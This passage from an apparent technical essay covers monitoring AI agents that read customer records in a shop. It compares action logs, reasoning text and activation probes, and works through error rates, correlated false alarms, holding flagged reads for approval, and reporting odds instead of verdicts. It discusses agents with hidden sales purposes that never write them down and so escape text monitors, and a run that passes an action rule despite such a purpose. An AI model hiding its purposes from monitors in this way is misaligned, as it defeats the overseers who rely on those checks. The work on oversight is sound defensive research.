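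The shop has to run both channels on the same tickets and count how often they are wrong together, because testing each one separately can't reveal this. On 10,000 honest test tickets, it should expect about 2 double false alarms if the errors are independent, 10 if the probe repeats a tenth of the text monitor's false alarms, and 50 if it repeats half.

### Whether more observation would help

Formal monitorability requires some continuation that would rule out every competing run, which is impossible when any flag might be wrong. A weaker, probabilistic version requires only that a monitor can make both false alarms and misses arbitrarily rare by observing for long enough.

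Some agents would pass this weaker test. Suppose an agent either has a lasting interest in sales or has none, and the monitor flags 20 per cent of reads in the first case and 1 per cent in the second, independently each time. The shop can learn little from one read. Over 100 reads, an agent with the interest collects about 20 flags and an agent without it collects about one. If the shop concludes that an agent has the interest when it collects seven or more flags, each kind of mistake has a probability below 1 in 10,000. More reads and a suitable threshold would reduce both probabilities further.

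The same 20 per cent could also arise if one interested agent in five writes about sales every time and the other four never do. The monitor would flag those four as rarely as it flags an honest agent, and a million more reads would not help. This is the probabilistic counterpart of two runs with identical logs. If an agent with the forbidden purpose and an agent without it produce every sequence of observations with the same probability, no monitor can do better than guess which is which.

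Even where the method works, it tests the agent's habits, while the ticket rule applies each time the agent reads a record. The result could justify the shop in withdrawing the agent, but not in telling a particular customer that the agent misused her record.

### What each channel may be used for

A channel can support a definite verdict only if none of its possible faults could change that verdict. A less reliable channel can still justify an investigation if enough of the runs it flags contain breaches to make them worth examining. An investigator using the text monitor alone would examine about 11 or 12 flagged runs for each breach found, and would miss 5 per cent of breaches. Examining only runs with two independent flags would reduce this to about 1.3 runs per breach, but 24 per cent of breaches would be missed.

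Even weaker evidence can justify restricting the agent's next action if a mistaken restriction is easy to undo. The agent writes its reasoning before it reads the record, so the shop can hold a flagged read until a supervisor approves it. This would delay about 1.1 per cent of runs. At a breach probability of 8.7 per cent, the delay is worthwhile if a breach harms the shop more than about 11.5 times as much as a delay does. Alamdari and colleagues tested similar interventions for rules about actions. One component estimates the risk that the agent will break a rule later in the run, and another then changes the agent's input or replaces its output. This reduced violations and largely preserved the agents' task performance.

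Applied to the three kinds of requirement, this gives:

| Requirement | Action trace | Reasoning text | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only: never export a record | Definite verdict, if the log is complete and accurate | Block the export tool when the agent writes that it plans to export | Hold an export for approval after a flag |
| Purpose: read a record only for the ticket | Investigate reads that the ticket did not need | Investigate a stated sales purpose, and hold the read | Investigate a flag, and hold the read |
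| Belief: do not tell a customer what you believe is false | Investigate messages that contradict a tool's result | Investigate, and hold the message, if the text contradicts it | Hold the message for a second check |

Only one case supports a definite verdict outright. For purpose and belief, the action trace or the text can support one only under an assumption about the agent. Silence justifies at most letting the agent continue. Because breaches are rare, even a long record of correct clearances is not evidence that a monitor works.

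### The specifier's options

Someone who has to write the requirement down can still choose between an action rule, a verdict with a condition attached, and a probability.

Weakening the requirement to an action rule such as G not export gives the firmest verdict. Numbered log entries deal with loss, and the verdict doesn't depend on how common sales purposes are or whether the agent's next version writes down its reasons. But run B, which includes a refund and has a hidden sales purpose, still passes. The rule suits a shop that is mainly worried about what might happen to the data afterwards.

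If the purpose itself matters, the specifier can keep the original formula and state the channel assumption beside it, as in "G(read → not other), on the assumption that every sales purpose in the text is real and that the log never loses *dropped*." The monitor's "violated" then means that the formula is violated if the assumption holds, and anyone who doubts the verdict can dispute the assumption. A method from Cimatti and colleagues can account for the channel's faults. It treats an uncertain observation as the set of all event sequences that could lie behind it, and its notation can express limits such as "at most one *b* between time 0 and time 7". The monitor returns a definite verdict only if all the sequences that also fit the assumption give the same verdict.

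An assumption of this kind allows no exceptions, so one counterexample in testing refutes it, but finding none does not prove it. If the shop checks 300 stated sales purposes and all are real, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 is false. This may justify acting on the assumption, but the word "violated" in a report will sound more certain than that. A shop that does find exceptions should report a probability instead of the verdict.

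A probability is the most honest report when the channel's error rates are known, but calculating it requires knowing how common the forbidden purpose is, and nobody has a reliable figure for hidden purposes. With the text monitor's original error rates, the probability that a flagged run is a breach is 49 per cent if one run in 100 has a sales purpose, 8.7 per cent if one in 1,000 does, and 0.9 per cent if one in 10,000 does. The shop can avoid part of the problem by reporting how much the observation changes the odds of a breach. However common the sales purpose is, a flag multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, and silence multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.99, or about a twentieth. After the drop in detection to 20 per cent, silence multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.99, or about 0.8. A reader would see at once from this figure that the channel had weakened, whereas "no violation found" would look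 the same before and after.
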